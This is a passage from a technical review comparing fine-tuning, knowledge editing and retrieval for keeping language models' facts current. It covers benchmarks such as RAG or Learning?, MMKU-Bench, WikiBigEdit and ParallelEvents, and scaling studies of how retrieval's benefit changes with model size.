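RING can therefore work without a search, but it still answers with a passage in its context, which it writes itself. That passage may be wrong, because the model sometimes distorts what it recalls, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest checking against external documents when exact citations matter. Updating RING's knowledge also requires more training.

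## Benchmarks of changing facts in 2025 and 2026: each method fails differently

Most of the tests described so far cover one version of each fact. In practice, a model also has to answer questions about the time before an update and tell successive versions apart. On several recent benchmarks that test these abilities, training and retrieval fail on different questions. Only one of these benchmarks also tests a trained model with retrieved text.

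### Keeping track of dates

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, collected 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 on subjects such as company leadership, sports transfers and economic policy. One series records the world's richest person. Elon Musk held the title at the start of 2024, Bernard Arnault from 28 January, Jeff Bezos from 5 March, Arnault again from 2 April and Musk again from 8 June. Larry Ellison then held it for one day in September 2025. The benchmark has four kinds of question about facts like these:

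- *Earlier facts* (111 questions), such as who was the richest person in March 2014.
- *Single dates* (513), such as who held the title on 20 August 2025.
- *Several dates* (218), such as everyone who held it during 2024.
- *Several sources* (59), such as which company's rising share price cost Musk the title on 10 September 2025. The answer is Oracle, which Ellison co-founded.

These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, in percent correct:

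| | Earlier facts | Single dates | Several dates | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 45.95 | 11.31 | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.14 | 71.15 | 4.13 | 10.17 |
| Retrieval | 10.81 | 80.31 | 39.91 | 16.95 |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 6.31 | 64.52 | 47.25 | 32.20 |
| Chronos (described below) | 50.45 | 92.40 | 63.76 | 61.02 |

After fine-tuning, the model could recall most single facts but could rarely list several of them. If it recalled each fact independently 71 percent of the time, it would get a list of three right about 36 percent of the time, but it did so only 4 percent of the time. Exact-match scoring lowers scores on lists, but retrieval scored 40 percent under the same rule. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to produce each fact only when a question named its date.

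Fine-tuning also reduced the number of correct answers about earlier facts from 51 to 39. That drop is only about 1.7 standard errors, but the score on 817 unrelated questions about common misconceptions also fell, from 45.5 to 40.3 percent, so the damage is probably real.

Retrieval did far worse on earlier facts, with 12 correct answers, but the design of the test explains much of this. The collection contains only facts from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt restricts the model to answering "using ONLY the retrieved factual statements". A model that follows this instruction can't name the richest person of 2014, even if it learned the answer in training. A collection that also covered earlier years, like the one in *StreamingQA*, would have avoided the problem.

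Liu and colleagues also tested *knowledge editing*, which alters particular facts by changing selected weights or adding a small set of new ones. After editing with a method called WISE, the model named Musk for all five 2024 dates in the richest-person series. The researchers attribute this to later edits overwriting earlier ones. But WISE scored 11.11 percent on single dates, almost the same as the untreated model, so the edits may never have had much effect.

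### Recalling what the collection lacks

Chronos is the retrieval method that Liu and colleagues propose. It doesn't train the model, but it does use the model's memory:

1. The model picks out the people and things in the question and the period it covers.
2. A search ranks the stored facts by both meaning and date.
3. The model lists dated events from that period that it remembers and that bear on the question.
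4. The model checks for gaps, then either adds facts or requests another search.
5. The system arranges everything in order of date, with a separate timeline for each person or thing, and the model answers from these timelines.

The second step is needed because embeddings barely distinguish facts that differ only in date. Chronos scores each fact by

$$0.75 \times \text{similarity} + 0.25 \times e^{-\Delta/180}$$

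where $\Delta$ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in the question. For a question about 5 March 2024, the fact about Bezos gets the full 0.25 for its date, and the one about Musk from 8 June gets 0.15. The formula treats earlier and later dates alike, which can favour the wrong fact. On 20 August 2025 Musk had held the title since June 2024, but Ellison's fact, from three weeks after the date in question, gets the higher date score. Chronos can still answer correctly because it retrieves four facts per search.

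The third step matters most for questions about earlier facts. GPT-4o with Chronos answered 63.96 percent of them correctly, but only 6.31 percent without this step. Removing the step raised scores on the three other kinds of question by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Old knowledge in the weights can therefore complement retrieved text without new training.

The drop exaggerates how much the recall step adds, though. The final prompt in Chronos also forbids outside knowledge, so the model can use what it remembers only if an earlier step has written it down. GPT-4o with no documents scored 61.26 percent on the same questions, three correct answers fewer than with Chronos. The recall step mostly restores knowledge that the final prompt had barred the model from using. A simpler prompt that let the model use both its memory and the retrieved facts might work as well, but Liu and colleagues didn't test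 one.

The Oracle question is a better example of memory and search working together. The search found that Oracle's share price had surged and that Ellison had become the richest person, but nothing connecting the two. In the fourth step, the model added that Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977. Removing this step lowered GPT-4o's score on questions with several sources from 71.19 to 52.54 percent, or by 11 questions. Some of that drop may come from losing the extra search.

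### New facts, changed facts and old ones

Chronos benefits from memories that are still correct. When a fact has changed, the old memory may compete with the new text, as EvoWiki's outdated-answer gap suggested. Fu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MMKU-Bench*, compared changed facts with entirely new ones, using about 25,000 facts and questions about images. For the changed facts, they took questions that two models already answered correctly and had GPT-4o invent a different answer to each. For the new facts, they used subjects that appeared in Wikipedia between February and November 2025. These are the main results, in percent correct:

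| | Changed facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B, gold context | 67.02 | 76.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, gold context | 69.44 | 79.36 |
| InternVL2.5 8B, full fine-tuning | 35.19 | 17.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, full fine-tuning | 38.40 | 18.16 |

With the right text in the prompt, both models scored 9 to 10 points lower on changed facts. Fu and colleagues attribute this to conflict with what the models had already learned. The old answer appeared in 6.5 percent of InternVL's responses and 5.0 percent of Qwen's, so repeating the old answer could account for more than half of the difference.

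However, the two sets of questions also cover different subjects. The changed facts are mostly about plants, animals and buildings, and the new ones about celebrities, films and sports. The changes are fictional too, such as an animal's habitat moving from Canada to Germany. A model that resists such a claim isn't necessarily bad at accepting real updates.

Fine-tuning produced the opposite pattern, with scores about twice as high on changed facts as on new ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can build on what it already knows about a familiar subject. The changed facts may also have easier answers, since a country is easier to learn or guess than the exact release date of a new game. On multiple-choice questions, which include the outdated answer as an option, even the fine-tuned models did better on new facts than on changed ones.

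Gold context beat fine-tuning by more than 30 points on both changed and new facts, and training on changed facts did more damage to the model, so these results don't support training on changed facts and retrieving new ones. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, full fine-tuning on new facts lowered Qwen's score from 82.2 to 72.5, while fine-tuning on changed facts lowered it to 30.3. A model damaged that badly would probably also be worse at using retrieved text, but Fu and colleagues didn't test any of their fine-tuned models with documents.

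In their January 2026 study of multi-hop questions, Yang and colleagues compared new facts with long-established ones, using questions about 2024 events for the new facts and QASC, a set of school science questions, for the established ones. In the table, the science figures are averages over seven fields, and all differences are in percentage points.

| | Retrieval's gain, science | Retrieval's gain, 2024 events | Supervised fine-tuning's lead over retrieval, science | Supervised fine-tuning's lead over retrieval, 2024 events |
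|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.2 | 37.8 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.0 | 39.4 | 18.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.2 | 42.7 | 12.2 | 13.1 |

Retrieval helped about 10 to 12 points more on the new events, as expected, since the weights contained nothing about them. Supervised fine-tuning scored highest overall, with 88.4 percent on the events for the instruction-tuned model. But its lead over retrieval was about as large on established science as on new events. If the lead came mainly from learning new facts, it should have been larger on the events. This again suggests that practice at the test format contributed to the lead, particularly since the fine-tuned models answered through an added output layer that could only choose among the listed options.

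### Half a million updates

A model in use for months needs many rounds of updates. Thede, Roth and colleagues tested repeated updating in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), using WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers about changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They applied the changes in eight rounds to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

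The simplest training method kept updating the same LoRA adapter. It worked reasonably well for the first 100,000 updates, but then the scores declined, eventually to the level of the untreated models or below. The other method, *merging*, limited each round's effect. After training, it set the new weights to

$$0.75 \times \text{previous weights} + 0.25 \times \text{newly trained weights}$$

and started the next round from there. This made early learning slower but prevented most of the forgetting.

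For retrieval, Thede and colleagues stored the update questions with their answers and put the two closest matches in the prompt. The table shows scores averaged over the five models and eight rounds.

| | Same question | Reworded question | Two-hop question | Similar fact that didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 45.4 | 43.3 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
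| One adapter, updated repeatedly | 52.8 | 47.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Adapter with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

The scoring probably gives partial credit, because the untreated models score 45.4 percent even though Thede and colleagues classify 82 percent of the questions as unsolved. Retrieval's score of 97.1 percent means little, because the store contains the exact question and its answer.

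The last column suggests that the model learned more than new facts from merging. Merging raised the score by 17.9 points on the questions used in training and by 10.7 points on similar facts that were supposed to stay the same. Some of those similar facts may also have been in the training data, but practice at answering short questions probably explains part of both gains.

On two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, retrieval lost nearly all of its advantage over merging. For example, a question might combine the facts that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, without mentioning the iPod, the link that a search would need. The search returned both facts for only about 10 percent of the questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

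Retrieval also had a form of forgetting. As the store grew, accuracy on reworded questions from earlier rounds declined because newer entries displaced the right ones in the search results. Better search could fix this without more training.

Knowledge editing held up worst. In a test on Llama 2, two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, broke the model within a few hundred edits, and WISE's accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits.

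### Why separate failures don't prove a combined gain

Liu, Fu, Yang, Thede and their colleagues all compared training with retrieval, but none gave retrieved text to a model trained on the same facts. Their results don't rule out a gain from combining the two. In WikiBigEdit, for example, the search for a two-hop question might return the fact about podcasts, and a trained model might supply Apple from its weights.

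Whether combining fine-tuning with retrieval helps depends on how much their failures overlap. On the single-date questions in *RAG or Learning?*, fine-tuning got 71 percent right and retrieval 80 percent. At least one method would be right on 94 percent of the questions if the two failed independently, but on only 80 percent if fine-tuning succeeded only where retrieval also did. The published averages are consistent with either case.

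The 94 percent figure assumes that someone always picks the right answer when the two methods disagree, so it doesn't predict how a combined model would score. A real model has to use either what it learned or what is in its prompt, and training can change which it uses. Ovadia and colleagues found that training raised accuracy without retrieved text but lowered it when retrieved text was provided.

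Better retrieval may also produce the gain without fine-tuning. Chronos reached 92.4 percent on the same single-date questions with a model that had not been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned model also remembered earlier facts less accurately than before, and its score on them without documents fell from 46 to 35 percent.

### A combined test on events that never happened

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, tested training and retrieval together. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes invented events from 2030 to 2035, including a football World Cup, a British election and a series of natural disasters. No model can have seen these events in training, and they don't contradict what models have already learned. The benchmark includes single-hop and multi-hop questions, as well as causal questions about an event's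 likely consequences, which the supplied facts don't state directly.

The training method, SYNAPSE, has two main stages. In the first, the model undergoes continued pretraining on news articles that GPT-4.1 writes about the events. For the second, GPT-4.1 writes questions, each with a preferred answer that includes reasoning and a rejected answer that is outdated, made up or an unnecessary refusal. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. If a question can't be answered from the facts, the preferred response is to decline. A final round of training on general examples helps the model keep its other skills.

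These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on 542 facts. The retrieval rows instead use IKE, which puts the facts in the prompt without training the model on them.

| | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Causal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 10 facts | 91.2 | 31.6 | 38.6 | 58.0 |
| Retrieval, 32 facts | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 | 64.2 |
| All 542 facts in the prompt | 92.9 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 62.4 |
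| SYNAPSE | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 | 73.7 |
| SYNAPSE and 10 retrieved facts | 98.5 | 54.8 | 76.9 | 79.1 |

(The last two overall scores are recalculated from the three kinds of question, because the published totals are slightly too high.)

The combination beats SYNAPSE alone by 5.4 points overall, or about 3.3 standard errors, and beats the best retrieval result by 15 points. It gains because the two methods fail on different questions. Of the questions that retrieval answered correctly and SYNAPSE didn't, 64 percent asked for exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding 10 retrieved facts fixed these errors. The two methods' gains still overlap heavily. The combined gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains only if the untreated model scored above about 53 percent, which is very unlikely for fictional events.

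Retrieved facts also lowered the score on causal questions from 84.3 to 76.9 percent (29 of 389 questions, or about 2.6 standard errors). Perhaps the model relied only on the listed facts when it should have reasoned beyond them. But in a larger test with 1,536 facts, adding 10 retrieved facts raised the causal score from 79.7 to 83.5 percent and the overall score from 72.5 to 78.7 percent.

SYNAPSE's large lead on causal questions may come more from willingness to answer than from knowledge. Models given the facts only in the prompt declined to answer 44 percent of these questions, while SYNAPSE trains a model not to refuse when it could answer. IKE's score fell when Zheng and colleagues gave it access to SYNAPSE's synthetic training data, so a lack of information wasn't the problem. Training a control model on documents about unrelated invented events would show how much of the lead comes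 from learning to reason about consequences and when to answer.

Zheng and colleagues also added retrieval to models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SYNAPSE with retrieval did better overall than these models, with its advantage mostly on multi-hop and causal questions, so the kind of training mattered here too.

Preparing the data for 542 facts took about 18 hours, and training took another 8 on two H100 chips, which is manageable for an occasional update. But Zheng and colleagues inserted all the facts at once and haven't tested repeated rounds of updates. In WikiBigEdit, the continually updated adapter lost what it had learned over repeated rounds.

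## How retrieval's value changes as a model learns more: a controlled scaling study

Developers had already trained most of the models in the earlier tests, so the experimenters didn't know exactly which documents the training had included. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* by training their own models from scratch. They could then measure how much retrieval helps a model that has learned little or a lot, and whether it helps to retrieve text that the model has already trained on. Their results depend on the measure. As a model learned more, retrieval did less to raise the probability the model gave to the right answer on most of their tests, but more to raise its accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

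### Models and stores with known contents

Singh and colleagues used the OLMo 2 design to train models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built document stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same web collection. Some stores contained only text that the model hadn't trained on, and others came from its own training data. Each larger store included everything in the smaller ones. The search always put five passages in the prompt.

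The tests were nine existing sets of questions, including SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations. The main measure was *gold-answer perplexity*:

$$p^{-1/n}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and $n$ is the number of characters in that answer. A model that is certain of the right answer scores 1, and higher scores are worse. If the right answer is "Ana Lindqvist" (13 characters), a model that gives it a probability of 1 percent scores 1.43, and one that gives it 10 percent scores 1.19. This measure changes smoothly even when the model is far from answering correctly, so it is easier to fit with a formula than accuracy is.

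### A law for retrieval's gain

Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to each set of questions:

$$\text{loss} = P - \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{m^{\delta}\,t^{\zeta}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $t$ is its training tokens per parameter divided by ten, and $r$ is the size of the store in billions of tokens. $P$ is the loss without retrieval, which falls as the model grows or trains on more text. Everything after the minus sign is the reduction in loss from retrieval. $C$ scales this reduction, and $\eta$ sets how quickly it grows with the size of the store.

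The exponents $\delta$ and $\zeta$ describe how the gain changes with model size and with training exposure, measured in tokens per parameter. A positive exponent means retrieval helps less as the model grows or trains longer, and a negative one means it helps more. If both were zero, retrieval would lower every model's loss by the same amount, and its interaction with training would be zero. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine sets.

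To test whether the extra exponents were worth including, the researchers hid all the retrieval results for some combinations of model size and training, fitted each formula to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden results.

| What the formula lets retrieval's gain depend on | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no retrieval term) | 9.24% |
| Store size only | 7.04% |
| Store size and training exposure | 6.98% |
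| Store size and model size | 6.67% |
| Store size, model size and training exposure | 6.29% |

The full law beat the fixed-gain law on all nine sets. The fixed-gain law uses only store size, so it predicts the same benefit for every model, which is typically too little for small models and too much for large ones. The improvement is modest, though, and most of it comes from accounting for model size.

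On SimpleQA, $\delta$ is 0.814. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model use the same store and have trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Retrieval's gain in the larger model, as a share of its gain in the smaller one, is

$$3^{-0.814} \approx 0.41$$

In this example, the larger model has trained on three times as much text as the smaller one. If retrieval lowers the smaller model's loss by 0.10, it lowers the larger model's by about 0.04. If both had trained on the same amount of text, the larger model would have fewer tokens per parameter, and the second exponent would also change the result.

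On CommonsenseQA, $\delta$ is −0.433, so tripling the model's size increases the gain by about 61 percent ($3^{0.433} \approx 1.61$). Perhaps web pages rarely state the answers to these questions directly, and a larger model can do more with loosely related text.

The SimpleQA result describes changes in probability, not in the number of correct answers. The share of questions answered exactly right barely changed across the experiment, so Singh and colleagues couldn't fit a useful law to it. The formula is also unreliable for very small models. When they left out one model size at a time and predicted its results from the others, the average error was 33.4 percent for the 30-million-parameter model and between 5.3 and 8.0 percent for the rest.

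Even when retrieval improves a model less, matching that improvement with training alone can take more tokens, because further pretraining helps a heavily trained model so little. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, each token in the retrieval store replaced about 0.4 training tokens for models trained on one token per parameter, 28 for those trained on ten per parameter, and 64 for those trained on a hundred. The same calculation gave erratic results on some other question sets, so only the general direction is informative.

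### Small stores gave most of the gain

In the typical case, a retrieval store with one token per model parameter gave 91 percent of the largest gain observed, and stores up to 20 times that size added little. By contrast, *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) found that larger stores kept improving results "without obvious saturation".

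The way retrieval helps may explain some of the difference. Singh and colleagues inspected the passages retrieved for factual questions and found that they were often on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. A modest random sample of the web is enough to supply related text, which can make the right answer more probable, but finding one obscure fact may take a far larger collection.

*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also found that the first documents helped most. The study tested Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on Natural Questions, with a web collection divided into 12 parts. Adding the first part let the models answer 16 to 21 percent of the questions they had got wrong without documents. The second part added only 3 to 4 percentage points.

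### Retrieving text the model has already seen

For their models of 728 million parameters and above, Singh and colleagues compared retrieving new text with retrieving text from the models' training data. Retrieving training text gave 72 to 92 percent of the gain from new text, so most of retrieval's benefit didn't depend on giving the model new information.

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, found much the same in larger models. They trained five models of 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters on web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and mathematics, then let the models search the same datasets. The smallest model scored 48.7 percent on the MMLU exam questions without documents and 60.6 percent with the full collection, most of which it had never trained on. When it could search only the exact text it had trained on, it scored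 58.6 percent, achieving 83 percent of the full gain.

Copied test questions don't explain the improvement. About 14 percent of the MMLU questions appeared in the datasets, but removing documents that shared a run of 16 tokens with a question barely changed the results.

Fang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA. It scored 1.5 percent without documents and 74.0 percent with them, although its original training probably included much of the same material.

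A developer who trains a model on some documents should therefore keep those documents available for retrieval. How much retrieval adds depends on how thoroughly the model has learned them. After EntiGraph's training on many rewritings, the gain from retrieval was only about 31 percent of its original size. Singh and colleagues' models had seen the text only in ordinary pretraining, without rewritings designed to teach it.

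The 72 to 92 percent figure comes from comparing one model using two different stores, so it doesn't show that training on a document makes retrieving it more useful. Measuring what training adds would require giving the same store to two models, only one of which had trained on its contents.

In a review of scaling studies, *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) lists three possible sources of a gain from retrieval: new information, better access to information the model has already encountered, and the extra computation from processing more text. If the model has already encountered the retrieved text, the gain can't come from new information, but it could come from either of the other two. Fang and colleagues suspect that extra processing contributes, because retrieval was equivalent to more additional pretraining in science and mathematics than in the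 humanities, where they had expected recall to matter more.

### Why probability and accuracy give opposite answers

Singh and colleagues fitted the same law to the error rate on six multiple-choice sets. Both exponents were negative on all six, meaning retrieval improved accuracy more in models that were larger or trained for longer. Gold-answer perplexity had shown the opposite pattern on every set except CommonsenseQA.

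Here is an invented example of how both can be true. It shows the probability that two models give to the right answer and to the most likely wrong one:

| | Right answer | Most likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, no documents | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Small model, with documents | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Large model, no documents | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Large model, with documents | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Retrieval multiplies the small model's probability for the right answer by eight, but the model still gives the wrong answer. The large model's probability only doubles, but its answer changes from wrong to right. Retrieval therefore improves perplexity more for the small model and accuracy more for the large one.

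A retrieved passage about the right topic can make several answers more likely. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports a similar effect from larger training runs, which usually raise the probabilities of right and wrong choices together. For a given probability on the right choice, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

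Singh and colleagues checked whether the reversal came from accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring. They used Brier loss, which compares the right choice's share of the probability with the shares of the other choices but still gives credit for small improvements. On five of the six sets, its exponents had the same sign as accuracy's. So the pattern changes once the score takes wrong answers into account, even if it doesn't depend on which answer the model picks.

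The same probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions on different scales. In the invented example, the large model gains 0.05 in plain probability and the small one only 0.007, but the small model improves more in perplexity. Emadi proves that rescaling a score can turn a positive interaction into a negative one without changing which system ranks higher, so any claim that training and retrieval reinforce each other has to specify the score.

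Larger models may also be better at using a passage. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models passages containing the answers to questions they had failed to answer correctly without documents. They then answered 0 percent correctly at 360 million parameters, 10.0 percent at 1.5 billion and 14.6 percent at 7 billion. These scores are unusually low, partly because the scoring rejected correct answers given in longer sentences. A passage could also contain the answer's words without supporting the answer, so only the upward trend is useful here.

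### Accuracy in models above 3 billion parameters

The accuracy pattern doesn't continue in Fang and colleagues' larger models. These are their MMLU scores, in percent correct, with the last two columns calculated from them:

| Parameters | No documents | With retrieval | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 23% |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 9.2 | 23% |
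| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 7.9 | 23% |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 6.7 | 23% |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 5.5 | 23% |

Retrieval's gain in points falls by more than half as models grow, but it removes almost exactly the same share of errors at every size. Larger models gain fewer points because they have fewer errors left to correct. As in the first worked example, this is the overlap we would expect if the two improvements worked independently.

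Models also benefit from learning more when documents are available. Going from the smallest model to the largest adds 27.6 points without retrieval and 21.2 with it. The interaction is therefore −6.4 points, but the largest model with retrieval is still easily the best system in the table. Some of the gain from using a larger model must come from better reasoning as well as from more facts.

Fang and colleagues also estimated how much more computation pretraining would need to match each model's score with retrieval. The estimate was 5.3 times as much for the smallest model, 7.2 times for the next and 2.9 times for the largest, with an average of 4.9. Emadi notes that these figures don't measure savings in money, because they compare retrieval with a curve for pretraining alone and leave out other costs of the complete system.

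The shape of the accuracy curve could reconcile these results with those of Singh and colleagues. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test often follows an S-shaped curve as models improve. A very small model performs close to guessing, and making the right answer somewhat more likely rarely changes its choice. The same help changes many choices in the middle of the curve, while near the top, few errors remain. Singh and colleagues' models may be on the lower part of the curve and Fang and colleagues' on the upper part. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies used different questions, stores and search systems.

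Ning and colleagues also found that larger models gained less from a larger collection on Natural Questions. Searching all 12 parts of the collection instead of one raised exact-match accuracy by 8.4 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter one, with the gain falling steadily as size increased. They nonetheless describe mid-sized models as benefiting most. Those models do catch up with the next larger model more easily, often by searching a collection only twice as large.

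### Applying the results to fine-tuning

Pretraining on billions of tokens of general text teaches a model facts and makes it better at reading. Fine-tuning on a small set of documents may add facts while leaving its reading unchanged or making it worse, as several earlier experiments found. The larger accuracy gains in heavily pretrained models may therefore come from better reading. If so, there is no reason to expect a developer's fine-tuning to produce them.

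The scaling study also can't settle ScienceMeter's claim that larger models gain little from further training when they have the right text. Singh and colleagues' models have at most 3 billion parameters, less than half as many as the smaller model in ScienceMeter, and none was trained further on the documents being tested.

The "new" text in the study was new to the models, but it came from the same web collection as their training data, so it was generally no more recent. The researchers also didn't select it to contradict what the models had learned. The law describes how retrieval's value changes as a model learns more from a fixed collection, and it has no term for learned facts that go out of date.
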